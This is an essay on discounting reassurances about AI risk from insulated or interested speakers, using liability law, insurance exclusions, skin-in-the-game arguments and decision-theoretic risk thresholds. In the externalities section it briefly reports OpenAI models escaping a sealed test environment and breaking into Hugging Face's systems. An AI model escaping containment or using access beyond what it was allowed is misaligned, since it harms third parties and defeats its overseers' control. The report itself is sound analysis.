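# How to weigh reassurance about AI risk from people who bear less of the downside

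## What it means to bear less of the downside

In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, put the chance of AI ending the world by 2030 at zero (Hong, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil*). Huang knows the AI industry about as well as anyone, but his company also sells more chips the faster the industry grows. How much less should his estimate count because of that interest?

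The question is much older than AI. People who say a technology is safe often gain from it, or would lose less than their listeners if it turned out to be dangerous. They also tend to know the most about it, because whoever makes a drug or runs a reactor has seen more of it than any outsider. Listeners who ignore everyone with a stake therefore lose much of the available knowledge, but they will sometimes be badly harmed if they believe them all.

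Here, reassurance means a claim that a risk is absent or small enough to accept. "The dam cannot burst" is reassurance, and so is "the dam might burst, but so rarely that the town should build below it". An interested party is a speaker who gains or loses depending on whether the audience believes the claim. Warnings can come from interested parties too, such as a firm that sells more flood defences when people fear floods. A speaker's share of the downside is the fraction of the total harm that would fall on that speaker if the claim proved false. If a burst dam would do $100 million of damage, and the engineer who passed it as safe would lose a $1 million house, her share of the downside is 1%. A speaker is insulated if their share of the downside is small compared with their share of the benefit. The engineer is insulated if she also owns half of the company that sells the dam's electricity.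 A villager with an identical house and 1% of the benefit is not insulated, because the two shares are equal.

A conflict of interest is something else again: a second interest, such as money or standing, that could sway a judgement owed to others. It is easy to run this together with a small share of the downside, but either can exist without the other. A ferry captain who earns a bonus for leaving on time has a conflict of interest when she tells passengers that the weather will hold. She also has as much to lose as anyone on board, because she will be on the boat. Now take a geologist on a fixed fee who tells a mountain village that the slope above it is stable. She would earn the same fee for the opposite answer, so she has no conflict, and she lives a thousand miles away, so she has almost no share of the downside either. The worry about the captain is that she will talk herself into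 sailing. The worry about the geologist is that she won't check her figures twice. (Thomas Midgley, the chemist behind leaded petrol, had the captain's problem in an extreme form, since he profited from the additive and breathed its vapour in front of reporters.)

### How a speaker comes to be insulated

The simplest way to bear less of the downside is for the harm to fall on someone else. Economists call this an externality, as when a factory pollutes a river that people downstream use. In July 2026 OpenAI acknowledged that its own models had escaped a sealed environment during a test of their hacking ability and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a report from CSIS, a Washington think tank. It asked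 OpenAI for a full log of what the agents had done and $100 million worth of computing for community defences, but OpenAI had not agreed when the report came out. The damage was slight, but anyone at OpenAI who had vouched for the test beforehand would have been vouching partly for the safety of other people's servers.

Where the law does make a company pay for the harm it causes, the company can only pay what it has. Shareholders in a limited company lose at most the money they put in. When claims exceed the company's assets, it goes bankrupt and the rest of the claims go unpaid. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof, because once a judgment exceeds what the company can pay, a larger one doesn't increase what it loses.

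Bearing less of the downside can change whether a company thinks a safety measure is worth buying. An expected loss is the probability of a loss multiplied by its size, so a 1% chance of losing $1,000 is an expected loss of $10. Suppose a firm has $100 million in assets and a 5% chance of an accident that would do $1 billion of damage. A $20 million safety system would cut that chance to 1%. For society, the system is well worth buying because it reduces the expected loss by 4% of $1 billion, or $40 million. But the firm can't lose more than its $100 million, so its own expected loss would fall by only $4 million, and it doesn't buy the system. Its managers could sincerely tell the public that the extra safety isn't worth the cost, because the firm would spend more on it than it would save.

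The economist Steven Shavell argued that parties who cannot pay in full will disregard any liability above their assets. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) applies this to young companies that sell AI legal advice with little money behind them. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, adds charity hazard, the hope of a government bailout that would limit a company's losses in the same way. Trout works for a firm that insures AI, and he recommends a carefully designed law requiring AI developers to carry insurance, so he is himself an interested party, although his employer did not fund the research.

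The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a chatbot company, shows how this can affect victims. Families had sued the company, claiming that their teenage children died by suicide or harmed themselves after using its product. In October 2026 it filed for bankruptcy with more than $50 million in debt and an opening bid of $20 million for its assets, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. High costs were a major cause, but the company also listed "potential litigation related liabilities" among the causes in court papers quoted by Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). If the assets sell for no more than the opening bid and insurance does not cover the claims, families who win their cases will have claims on a fund too small to pay everyone.

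The biggest developers, by contrast, can pay for large harms. CSIS reports that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement out of its own funds, so it is not judgment-proof for harms of that size. OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks reportedly covers only up to about $300 million, but the company can also draw on its own money. Bankruptcy shields such companies only when damages exceed everything they own. Catastrophic harms would do that, and they are the harms the public most wants reassurance about.

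Sometimes a government limits a company's liability in advance. Private insurers in the 1950s would not cover commercial nuclear power at any price that utilities could pay, and in 1957 the US Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry owes after an accident and backs it with federal money. Congress has since extended the act to 2065. Trout's earlier paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), argues that such a cap, though it appears only to protect the operator, can improve on unlimited liability. A company's solvency already limits what victims can recover, so they can recover more if the law sets the cap well above the company's assets and requires insurance up to the cap. With a $500 million cap and compulsory insurance, victims of the $100 million firm described earlier could recover five times as much. Whether the firm would take more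 care is less certain, because that depends on the insurer charging careless customers higher premiums.

AI companies also cap their liability by contract. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to what the customer paid in the preceding twelve months, and CSIS finds comparable terms at Anthropic and other developers. The developers do promise to protect customers against intellectual property claims, but not against claims of wrongful death, bodily injury or fraud. The caps bind only the customers who sign the contracts, so anyone else who is injured can still sue the developer. The caps shift losses onto the businesses that use AI, and smaller businesses often lack both the insurance to cover these losses and the bargaining power to refuse the terms.

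A person who speaks for a company has more protection than the company itself. Insulation depends on how much of the harm a speaker bears relative to their share of the gain, so taking more of the gain also increases it. In *The Skin In The Game Heuristic for Protection Against Tail Events*, Taleb and Sandis (2013) give the example of corporate managers, who collect bonuses after good years and pay nothing back after bad ones. By their account, the US stock market cost investors up to two trillion dollars between 2000 and 2010, compared with holding cash or treasury bills, while managers were paid more than four hundred billion dollars.

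Time can insulate a speaker as well. A minister who will leave office in three years, or a founder who is eighty, may never face a harm that takes thirty years to appear. Taleb and Sandis count reputation as a form of exposure, which seems right, but they note that it stops restraining officials when nobody can trace a delayed harm back to them. Old age alone is probably a weak protection, since most people care what happens to their grandchildren. Wealth helps against any harm that isn't total. If AI eliminated many jobs, a person living on shares in AI companies might still gain overall, and if it made the power supply unreliable, someone with a generator and a second house would be less affected.

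People can also bear less of the downside because of their values. Some people in and around AI research think it would be acceptable, or even welcome, for machines to replace humanity as a next step in the growth of intelligence. Someone who believes this could die along with everyone else and not count the outcome as a loss. If they promise that things will turn out well, it helps to ask whether that includes humanity being replaced.

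### What insurers are doing

Unlike most parties to the argument about AI risk, insurers lose money directly when they underestimate it. Until recently most US business policies did not mention AI, and insurers paid for AI losses by default, an arrangement coverage lawyers call "silent AI" (Lyons, *Arising Out of AI?*, 2026). That arrangement is now ending. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the standard wording that most US liability insurers build on, introduced three optional clauses that remove AI cover. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI, according to *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026). The insurer W. R. Berkley wrote its own "absolute" exclusion for any "actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone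 could void the cover.

Insurers have quickly adopted generative AI exclusions. *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026) cites a review of state filings that found 2,369 exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026. According to CSIS, more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions in 2026. CSIS also cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved more than 80% of requests from large insurers' subsidiaries.

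The firms that would have to pay for AI's mistakes are backing away, while the firms that would not have to pay call it safe. This contrast doesn't prove that the risk is large, because an insurer may also back away from a risk whose size it doesn't know. Insurers base premiums on past claims, and there are few of these for AI. In October 2026, John Doyle, the chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, spoke of "very limited claim activity to date" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). The losses that have occurred vary widely in size. CSIS lists one of 812 Canadian dollars, over false information from Air Canada's chatbot, alongside Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement. An insurer also can't easily see which models a customer runs, or how carefully.

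Insurers also face the risk of many losses happening at once. Fire insurance works because warehouses in different states rarely burn at the same time, so premiums from all the owners cover the losses of the few who have fires. But a fault in one widely used AI model could harm thousands of customers in the same week. Lyons gives a smaller example in which a badly calibrated vision system on a production line passes an entire defective run, leading to thousands of identical claims instead of one. An insurer could sensibly refuse to cover such risks even if it thought the expected loss was modest.

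One way to weigh the two readings is with a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if one hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the other is true. If 80% of people with flu run a fever and 10% of people with a cold do, a fever has a likelihood ratio of 8 in favour of flu. Suppose, with invented figures, that an insurer would exclude AI with probability 0.9 if it had good grounds to expect heavy losses, and 0.7 if it merely lacked data. The ratio is then about 1.3, so the exclusions are only slight evidence that insurers have good grounds to expect heavy losses.

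Insurers' behaviour elsewhere also suggests a low ratio. They excluded hacking losses from standard policies about two decades ago, before anyone had shown how large those losses would be, and then built a profitable business in separate cyber policies. A few already sell AI cover. Munich Re, for example, insures the performance of an AI mortgage-screening tool that it has evaluated itself. Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates* reports that some British insurers now expressly cover AI in their main commercial policies. The American insurer AIG obtained permission to exclude AI but said it had no current plans to do so. Insurers have an interest here too, since at least until customers notice, an insurer gains by removing a risk from a policy and charging the same premium.

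So the exclusions are poor evidence that AI is very dangerous, but better evidence against the claim that the risk is well understood and negligible. An insurer that believed this claim could sell AI cover widely and keep nearly all of the premium. CSIS cites a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in which more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for explicit generative AI cover. Yet the specialist policies on offer cover at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. This evidence concerns ordinary commercial harm, such as injuries, privacy breaches and copyright infringement. Insurers have no reason to form a view on human extinction, because they would never have to pay claims for it.

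### Skin in the game

Looking at what insurers will cover, and not only at what they say, follows a general rule defended by Nassim Taleb, a former trader who writes about rare events, and the philosopher Constantine Sandis. Their rule, known as "skin in the game", is that anyone involved in an action that might harm others, even with a small probability, should stand to suffer some damage from it. They treat it chiefly as a moral rule about who may impose risks on whom, but they also use it to advise listeners to pay attention to forecasters who will lose something if they are wrong, and to look at what people have in their portfolios before listening to what they think.

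Their favourite precedent is the law of Hammurabi, about 3,800 years old, which required the death of a builder whose house collapsed and killed its owner. They argue that a builder always knows more than the client about where the weak points are, can hide them in the foundations, and can usually fool an inspector, so the remedy is to give the builder a reason not to hide them.

The best place to hide a risk, they argue, is in events too rare to show up in anyone's record. They model a manager who takes a cut of every gain, pays nothing towards a loss, and loses the job after the first bad year. If the years are independent of one another, the manager's expected pay over a long career is roughly

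$$\gamma \, G \, \frac{F}{1-F}$$

where $\gamma$ is the manager's cut, $G$ is the average gain in a good year, and $F$ is the probability that a year is good. The size of the loss in a bad year appears nowhere in the formula.

In a made-up example, a cautious strategy earns $10 million in 80% of years and loses $10 million in the rest, giving investors an average profit of $6 million a year before fees. A reckless strategy earns $10 million in 99% of years and loses $2 billion in the other 1%, for an average loss of about $10 million a year. A manager who takes 20% of the profits can expect to make $8 million from the cautious strategy before its first losing year, and $198 million from the reckless one. The reckless strategy also produces the better record, with about a three in four chance of thirty profitable years in a row. A clean record is therefore what we should expect from someone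 hiding the risk of a rare disaster. Forecasters face a similar temptation, since someone who predicts every January that there will be no catastrophe that year will nearly always be right.

Exposure also filters out people with poor judgment. Bad drivers eventually crash and leave the road, and bad forecasters who bet on their own forecasts go broke and stop forecasting. Someone who isn't harmed by their mistakes can keep making them indefinitely.

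This rule makes a good deal of sense, but it seems to conflict with the usual view that advisers should have nothing at stake. I would trust a disinterested geologist's opinion of a slope over that of a developer selling houses beneath it, even if he plans to live in one of them. The two ideas are compatible if we distinguish a stake in what the answer is from a stake in whether it is right. The ideal adviser earns the same fee whether the answer is yes or no, and forfeits it if the answer turns out to be wrong.

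Exposure also shows only that a speaker is sincere, and sincere people make mistakes. Taleb and Sandis call the rule necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and they cite research on overconfident chief executives who invest heavily in their own companies and take more risk as a result. The rule applies to warnings too. Someone who urges the world to give up a useful technology, and would lose nothing if the danger proved imaginary, has no skin in the game either. Finally, the rule can filter out bad risk-takers only if society survives their failures. It can remove bad drivers from the road over many years, but it can't protect against a disaster that happens once and leaves no one to learn from it.

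The main objection to discounting what Huang says comes from that last kind of disaster. If AI killed everyone, it would kill him, his family and his shareholders, and no bankruptcy, liability cap or second house would protect them. On this view, he passes the skin-in-the-game test because he has everything at stake, and his estimate of zero deserves the respect due to someone who is betting his own life on it.

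The objection is serious because extinction rules out most of the ways someone could be insulated from the downside, but age, values and a large share of the gains can still make a difference. A chief executive would lose one life out of some eight billion, the same share of the downside as anyone else, but his share of the gains if AI goes well could be thousands of times larger. Whether that would lead a sensible person to accept a greater risk of death depends on how much extra wealth is worth to someone already rich, and on how much he values the years he would lose. Settling this requires arithmetic, starting with the probability of disaster at which a given gain stops being worth the gamble.

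## How unequal stakes change the risk a person will accept

Suppose a town must decide whether to let a company build a chemical plant. If the plant runs safely it will bring benefits worth $100 million, and if it explodes it will do $9.9 billion of damage. Call the benefit $B$, the loss $L$ and the probability of an explosion $p$. The town should go ahead only if the expected benefit is greater than the expected loss:

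$$(1-p)\,B > p\,L$$

Solving for $p$ gives

$$p < \frac{B}{B+L}$$

The fraction on the right is the risk threshold, the probability of harm above which going ahead is worse than holding back. With these figures, the threshold is 100/(100 + 9,900), or 1%.

The plant's owner faces a different calculation. If she would receive a share $b$ of the benefit and bear a share $l$ of the loss, going ahead is good for her as long as

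$$p < \frac{bB}{bB+lL}$$

Suppose she would collect 10% of the benefit but bear only 0.1% of the loss. She stands to gain $10 million or lose $9.9 million, so she would accept a risk of up to about 50%. She can honestly tell the town that the plant is safe enough while believing it is almost as likely to explode as not. The town learns only that she puts the risk below about 50%, but it needs to know whether the risk is below 1%.

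The owner's threshold differs from the town's only because her share of the benefit differs from her share of the loss. An owner with 10% of each would have the town's threshold of 1%, and so would an owner with 0.1% of each. The same reasoning applies to warnings. A neighbour who would bear 10% of the loss and receive 0.1% of the benefit has a threshold of about 0.01%. When she honestly calls the plant too dangerous, the town learns only that she puts the risk above 0.01%, and her estimate could still be far below the town's threshold.

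### When the speaker would die too

Huang would die if humanity went extinct, whereas the plant's owner, or at least her fortune, would survive an explosion. But two people who would both die can still accept very different risks. Suppose each counts their own death as a loss of 99 and leaves out everyone else's life. Someone who would gain 1 if AI went well should accept a risk of up to 1%, while someone who would gain 25 should accept up to 25/124, or about 20%.

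Counting other lives narrows the gap quickly. Suppose the man would gain 25 or lose 99, everyone else would gain 1 or lose 99, and he cares about ten of these people as much as he cares about himself. His total gain is then 35 and his total loss 1,089, so his threshold falls from 20% to about 3%. If he instead gave each of eight billion strangers a hundred-millionth of the weight he gives himself, it would fall to 1.3%. His threshold falls because these people don't share his larger gain. If the ten were relatives who would each gain 25 as well, it would stay at 20%.

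So a little concern for everyone would almost be enough if people multiplied it by eight billion, but hardly anyone does. And a person who does care about everyone can still accept a high risk if he thinks AI will bring everyone a gain of 25. The disagreement is then about how good the technology will be, and his own interest may also influence his view of that.

Sharing the danger is also a weak reason to spend money on reducing it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Matheny (2007), who calls extinction risks market failures because an individual gets no perceptible benefit from paying to reduce them. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion and lowers the chance of extinction by one in ten thousand. At $10 million per life, a common American figure, it is worth $1,000 to each person, or about $340 billion to the population of the United States.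 A founder who valued his own life a hundred times as highly, and counted only his own survival, would pay at most $100,000 towards it.

### What more wealth and longer life are worth

Whether anyone really stands to gain 25 against a loss of 99 depends on what they would gain. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones asked how large a risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. In his main model, a planner who counts everyone equally can keep an economy that grows at 2% a year, or adopt AI that raises growth to 10% but carries a single, immediate risk of killing everyone. Jones starts from the estimate that Americans value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 they consume in a year.

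The answer turns on risk aversion, which here measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. When it is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's welfare. When it is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and no amount of wealth can lift welfare above a fixed ceiling. Jones also considers an AI that delivers infinite consumption at once, and one that halves the death rate, so that people live for 200 years on average instead of 100. These are the highest risks of extinction that his planner would accept:

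| Risk aversion | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

Everyone in Jones's model has equal stakes, yet the accepted risk ranges from about 2% to 95%. Accepting a high risk may therefore reflect a view about how much wealth matters, and doesn't prove that a speaker is insulated or selfish. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of a tenth of the population. Jones notes that many people would disagree, and they would accept less risk.

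Jones concludes that poor people have more reason than rich people to risk their lives for higher living standards. At a risk aversion of 2, the model implies that an average American should accept a 7% risk of death for infinite consumption. For someone who already consumes a hundred times as much, the same formula gives about 0.07%, because that person is already close to the maximum well-being that consumption can provide. By this reasoning, a billionaire who cared only about what money can buy should be among the most cautious people, so greed alone would not explain a billionaire's willingness to take a large risk.

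But founders and chief executives may want things that don't lose their value as quickly as extra money does, such as fame, influence or being first. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way either. Jones's model measures them in the same units as the risk of death, which is why halving the death rate raises the accepted risk from 4.9% to 29% at a risk aversion of 2.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, if only the interests of people now alive counted. On average they have about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Success would then add 1,360 years and a fatal failure would take away 40, so launching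 would raise life expectancy as long as the risk of death was below 1,360/1,400, or about 97%. He compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient, and rejects the usual comparison with Russian roulette because people who refuse to play will die anyway.

The 97% threshold depends almost entirely on the 1,400-year figure. If success added only 20 years to the average life, the threshold would be 33%. Bostrom concedes that people don't value every extra year equally, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once. But the threshold falls only to about 93% when he applies a rate of diminishing value from health economics. So someone who owns no shares in any AI company and hopes not to die of old age could sincerely call AI a risk worth taking while expecting it to kill everyone.

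### What waiting can buy

All these thresholds compare going ahead with never going ahead, but it is usually also possible to wait and find out more. Suppose that waiting a year would cost the town $10 million of the plant's $100 million benefit and would show for certain whether the design was sound. Compared with waiting, building now would gain the town $10 million if the design was sound and lose it $9.9 billion if it wasn't. The threshold for building now is therefore 10/(10 + 9,900), or about 0.1%, a tenth of the earlier threshold. Even a test that caught only half of the dangerous designs would lower the threshold to 0.2%.

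Waiting is worth this much because an explosion is irreversible. Suppose the town could instead shut the plant at the first sign of trouble, after only $100 million of damage. It could then learn by running the plant, and its threshold for building now would be 9%. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that a society may do best to delay a technology with large benefits and large harms if some of the harms are hard to reverse.

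Bostrom's own equations show how much waiting can change the answer. He lets safety research shrink the risk every year while people go on dying of other causes. From his solution for the best launch date, launching at once is best only if the risk is below

$$\frac{m_0 - m_1}{m_0 + r}$$

where $m_0$ is the yearly death rate today (1/40), $m_1$ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and $r$ is the rate at which research reduces the risk. If research achieves nothing, $r$ is zero and the threshold is the familiar 97%. If research cuts the risk by 20% a year, $r$ is 0.22 and the threshold is about 10%. If it halves the risk every year, the threshold is about 3%. Someone who faced a 20% risk, with research cutting it by a fifth each year, should wait about three years for it to fall to 10%. These figures still count nobody's interests but those of people now alive, and still assume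 that success would bring them 1,400 years.

Bostrom mostly recommends short waits, from a few months to a few years. He thinks the best time to pause is after developers have built a system capable enough to launch, when they can test the system itself, and he sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that tests are worth little unless the people in charge are willing to change their plans in response to the results.

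A company can lose much more from delay than the public does. If a rival opened a plant during a year's delay, the town would still get most of the benefit, but the original owner might lose the whole $10 million she had hoped to make. Her threshold for building now would then still be 50%, while the town's would have fallen to 0.1%. The chance to wait therefore widens the gap between the risk a company in a race will accept and the risk everyone else will accept, even if nobody's share of the downside has changed.

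### The people who cannot wait

People also die while superintelligence is delayed. Bostrom points out that about 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. Some of them would live if superintelligence arrived a year earlier, though not all, since new treatments take time to test and distribute. In his model, a patient with one year to live would accept an immediate launch at a risk of up to 82%, even when research is cutting the risk by 20% a year. For someone with 60 years left, the limit is about 7%.

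People who urge caution can also be insulated from the consequences of their advice. A healthy, well-paid researcher of thirty can call for a ten-year pause and expect to be alive and comfortable when it ends. Bostrom argues that the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. He also worries that if the people who control the timing are never very old or very ill, each group of them might have its own reasons to keep putting the launch off. It is therefore fair to ask what a speaker would lose by being wrong, whether they are offering reassurance or saying that society can wait.

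But people's preferences don't depend only on self-interest. An old woman may prefer a later launch of superintelligence for her grandchildren's sake, although, as Bostrom notes, they may prefer an earlier one for hers. A reader in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected that counting life-years leaves out ordinary people's wish that the world not end. Olle Häggström is 58 and should be more impatient than most under Bostrom's model, but in *Full speed ahead* he calls the paper's case for speed abhorrent in present circumstances.

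The case for hurrying also depends on having no safer route to the same cures. If narrower AI tools could slow ageing without a superintelligence, the sick would have much less to gain from an early launch, and Bostrom accepts that such a breakthrough could justify a much longer wait. He also says a pause could push work to less careful developers or into secret military programmes, or let computing power accumulate, making progress more abrupt when the pause ended. These are reasons to doubt that risk would fall during a real pause as it does in his equations, but they don't show that extinction would be any less harmful.

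### Do huge stakes let tiny probabilities decide everything?

The threshold formula is hard to apply when the loss is very large, because the threshold falls towards zero as the loss grows. If extinction would be a hundred million times as bad as AI would be good, society should refuse a risk of one in ten million, and no one can tell whether an unprecedented event is that unlikely. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner, especially one who cares a lot about the future, would give up a substantial share of consumption to avoid even a long-run extinction risk that looks almost negligible. In Jones's model, if AI doesn't lengthen lives and the planner doesn't discount the future, no risk is worth taking, even for infinite consumption.

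Critics say that reasoning like this would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Richard Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, finds the same reasoning in Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of God's existence justifies faith because the reward is so great. He also finds it in Plato, where Socrates defends inquiry although it may never yield knowledge. If knowledge is worth a thousand times the effort of looking for it, looking makes sense even if the chance of finding it is only about one in a thousand.

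Socrates' example shows that large stakes can favour boldness as easily as caution. AI might also prevent extinction, for instance by helping to stop an engineered pandemic. If going ahead would add one chance of extinction and remove another, the loss is equally large either way, so the decision depends only on which chance is larger. Jones's model can also favour boldness just as strongly as caution. When AI halves the death rate and the planner gives great weight to future people, who would also live longer, the acceptable risk rises above 90%. Anyone who uses the vast number of future lives to argue for caution must also count what those lives might gain from AI.

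Another reply is to cap how good or bad an outcome can be. Jones's more cautious results depend on such a cap, which is why infinite consumption justifies only a 2.6% risk at a risk aversion of 3. A cap on the badness of extinction would similarly stop the threshold from falling to zero, though people will disagree about where to set it.

The charge is fair against an argument that describes a terrible outcome without evidence that it is at all likely. It doesn't apply when the evidence supports a probability of, say, 5%, because a loss 99 times the benefit is then enough to justify holding back, even without counting trillions of future lives. A critic can't simply assume that the probability is tiny, because that assumption is also a reassurance and needs evidence.

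### Why not just ask for the probability?

If "safe enough" mixes a speaker's estimate of the risk with their own threshold for accepting it, the obvious remedy is to ask for the estimate alone. Since the 1950s, philosophers of science have debated whether the estimate can be separated from the threshold. They call the problem inductive risk, meaning the risk of being wrong when one accepts or rejects a hypothesis.

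Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that because evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, a scientist who accepts one must decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it has to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project scientists had required before they accepted that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves that question.

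Jeffrey replied that scientists should report probabilities and leave each user to weigh the consequences, rather than accept or reject hypotheses themselves. Suppose a laboratory has tested a batch of polio vaccine for live virus. A doctor may want to give it to a child and a vet to a monkey, and the same probability of contamination could be low enough for the monkey but too high for the child. If the laboratory simply declared the batch safe, that verdict would be wrong for the child.

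Rudner had anticipated this reply. He argued that reporting a probability of 2% means accepting the hypothesis that it is 2%, so the same problem returns. Jeffrey answered that a scientist need not accept that hypothesis either, though he considered the objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view. On this narrow point, Jeffrey's position seems to work better in practice, because a listener can do far more with "about 2%, but it could be 5%" than with "safe".

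The philosopher Heather Douglas raises a harder problem for him in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. People treat scientists' statements as authoritative and act on them, so scientists share responsibility for foreseeable mistakes. More importantly, the consequences of error matter long before anyone reports a probability, when researchers choose their methods, decide which data to trust and interpret the results. The people who use the final figure never see most of these choices, so they can't correct for them.

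Her main example is statistical significance, the standard a result must meet before researchers treat it as more than chance. Imagine a company that exposes 50 rats to a solvent and finds tumours in eight of them, against three in 50 unexposed rats. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, about 10% of the time. The common standard requires that figure to be below 5%, so the company can report no significant increase in cancer. If the threshold were 20%, the same result would count as evidence of danger. For a given experiment, a stricter standard means fewer false alarms but more missed dangers, and reducing both requires a better experiment, such as one with more rats. A company that would lose sales from a false alarm but lose little from a missed danger has a reason to prefer the stricter standard, which it can apply without lying about its results.

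These choices must therefore rest on someone's view of how bad each kind of error would be, which leaves open whose view to use. In *What Is Epistemic Public Trust in Science?*, Irzik and Kurtulmus compare two teaching assistants who each report a student for cheating. Both are honest and competent, but one worries most about accusing an innocent student and the other about letting a cheater escape. A professor who shares the first worry has good reason to act more readily on the first assistant's report. Irzik and Kurtulmus argue that the public can likewise trust scientists more fully if the scientists weigh the two kinds of error as the public would.

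Members of the public also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. A dying patient and a healthy one may want different standards for the same drug, and Douglas argues in *Values in Science* that weaker evidence can be enough for a treatment when the disease is deadly and has no other remedy. Giving everyone a veto wouldn't work, because a person who gains nothing from a project would refuse any risk from it. When a decision exposes everyone to the same danger, the most defensible risk threshold counts everyone's gains and losses, including those of the people who would suffer from delay. It should not be the speaker's own threshold, whether the speaker is the plant's owner or its most frightened neighbour.

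None of this refutes Huang's estimate. He put the probability at zero, and anyone would accept a risk that was truly zero, however little they stood to gain. People do say "zero" when they mean a risk too small to bother with, and how small that is depends on what they stand to gain and lose. But if Huang meant zero literally, the level of risk he would accept can't explain his estimate. Unequal stakes could have affected only how he reached it or what he left out when he announced it.

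## How much an interested party's word is worth as evidence

If a listener has only Huang's estimate and not his reasons, how far it should change the listener's mind depends on how likely Huang would have been to say the same thing if the danger were real.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 new products are dangerous, so a given product has a 10% chance of being dangerous. The companies that make them say that 95% of the safe products are safe, and they say the same of 90% of the dangerous ones. They therefore vouch for 855 safe products and 90 dangerous ones. The reassurance is very weak evidence of safety, because about 9.5% of the 945 products that come with it are dangerous, compared with 10% of all the products.

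Now suppose a disinterested expert calls 90% of the safe products safe, but only 30% of the dangerous ones. She vouches for 810 safe products and 30 dangerous ones, so her reassurance lowers the risk to about 3.6%. She is less likely than the companies to call a safe product safe, but her word is better evidence because she usually doesn't call dangerous products safe.

The calculation is the same whatever the companies' reasons for vouching for so many dangerous products. Some may be lying, while others have talked themselves into believing the products are safe or never looked very hard. So a listener who decides that a chief executive is honest doesn't yet have a reason to believe him. Each additional company's assurance adds only a little evidence. It would take about twenty of these companies, all reaching the same view independently, to match the one expert, and companies in the same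 industry rarely form their views independently.

### Why "they would say that" is not evidence of danger

An interested party's reassurance usually deserves less weight, but it usually isn't a sign of danger. Discounting it completely leaves a listener who started at a 10% risk still at 10%. For the word "safe" to raise that to 30%, companies would have to be nearly four times as likely to say it about a dangerous product as about a safe one. If they vouched for 90% of the dangerous products, they could vouch for only 23% of the safe ones, and they would have little reason to hold back on so many safe products. Huang's interest in selling chips is a reason to give his zero little weight, but not to think AI more dangerous than one did before he spoke.

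Reassurance is evidence of danger when people are more likely to offer it if the danger is real. Suppose 10% of banks are in trouble, and 60% of those announce, without being asked, that their customers' money is safe. If only 5% of sound banks do the same, a bank that makes this announcement has a 57% chance of being in trouble. But if a regulator required every bank to answer the question, they would all give the same answer and customers would learn nothing from it. So it matters whether a speaker volunteered the reassurance or was replying to a journalist.

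### Statements against interest

The same companies sometimes warn that a product is dangerous. They do so for 10 of the 100 dangerous products and 45 of the 900 safe ones, so a product that gets a warning has about an 18% chance of being dangerous. The warning changes the risk much more than their reassurance did. Such a warning is a statement against interest, a claim that harms the speaker if the audience believes it. American courts generally exclude second-hand reports of what someone said, but they admit some statements against interest when the speaker can't testify, on the theory that people don't invent things that hurt them.

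The table gives results for these speakers and two others. One is a cautious company that almost never warns about a safe product. The other is a firm that sells flood defences and so gains from alarm. In its case, "safe" means that a town won't flood.

| Speaker | Says "safe" when it is safe | Says "safe" when it is dangerous | Risk after "safe" | Risk after a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 95% | 90% | 9.5% | 18% |
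| Disinterested expert | 90% | 30% | 3.6% | 44% |
| Company that rarely gives false warnings | 99.5% | 90% | 9.1% | 69% |
| Seller of flood defences | 10% | 5% | 10.5% minus 5.2 points, or 5.3% | 10.5% |

In the last row, which mirrors the first, a warning from the seller of flood defences moves the estimate only slightly, to 10.5%. The seller's rare admission that a town is safe lowers the estimate to 5.3%, which is 5.2 points below the estimate after a warning. Warnings from people who gain from alarm deserve the same discount as reassurance from people who gain from calm.

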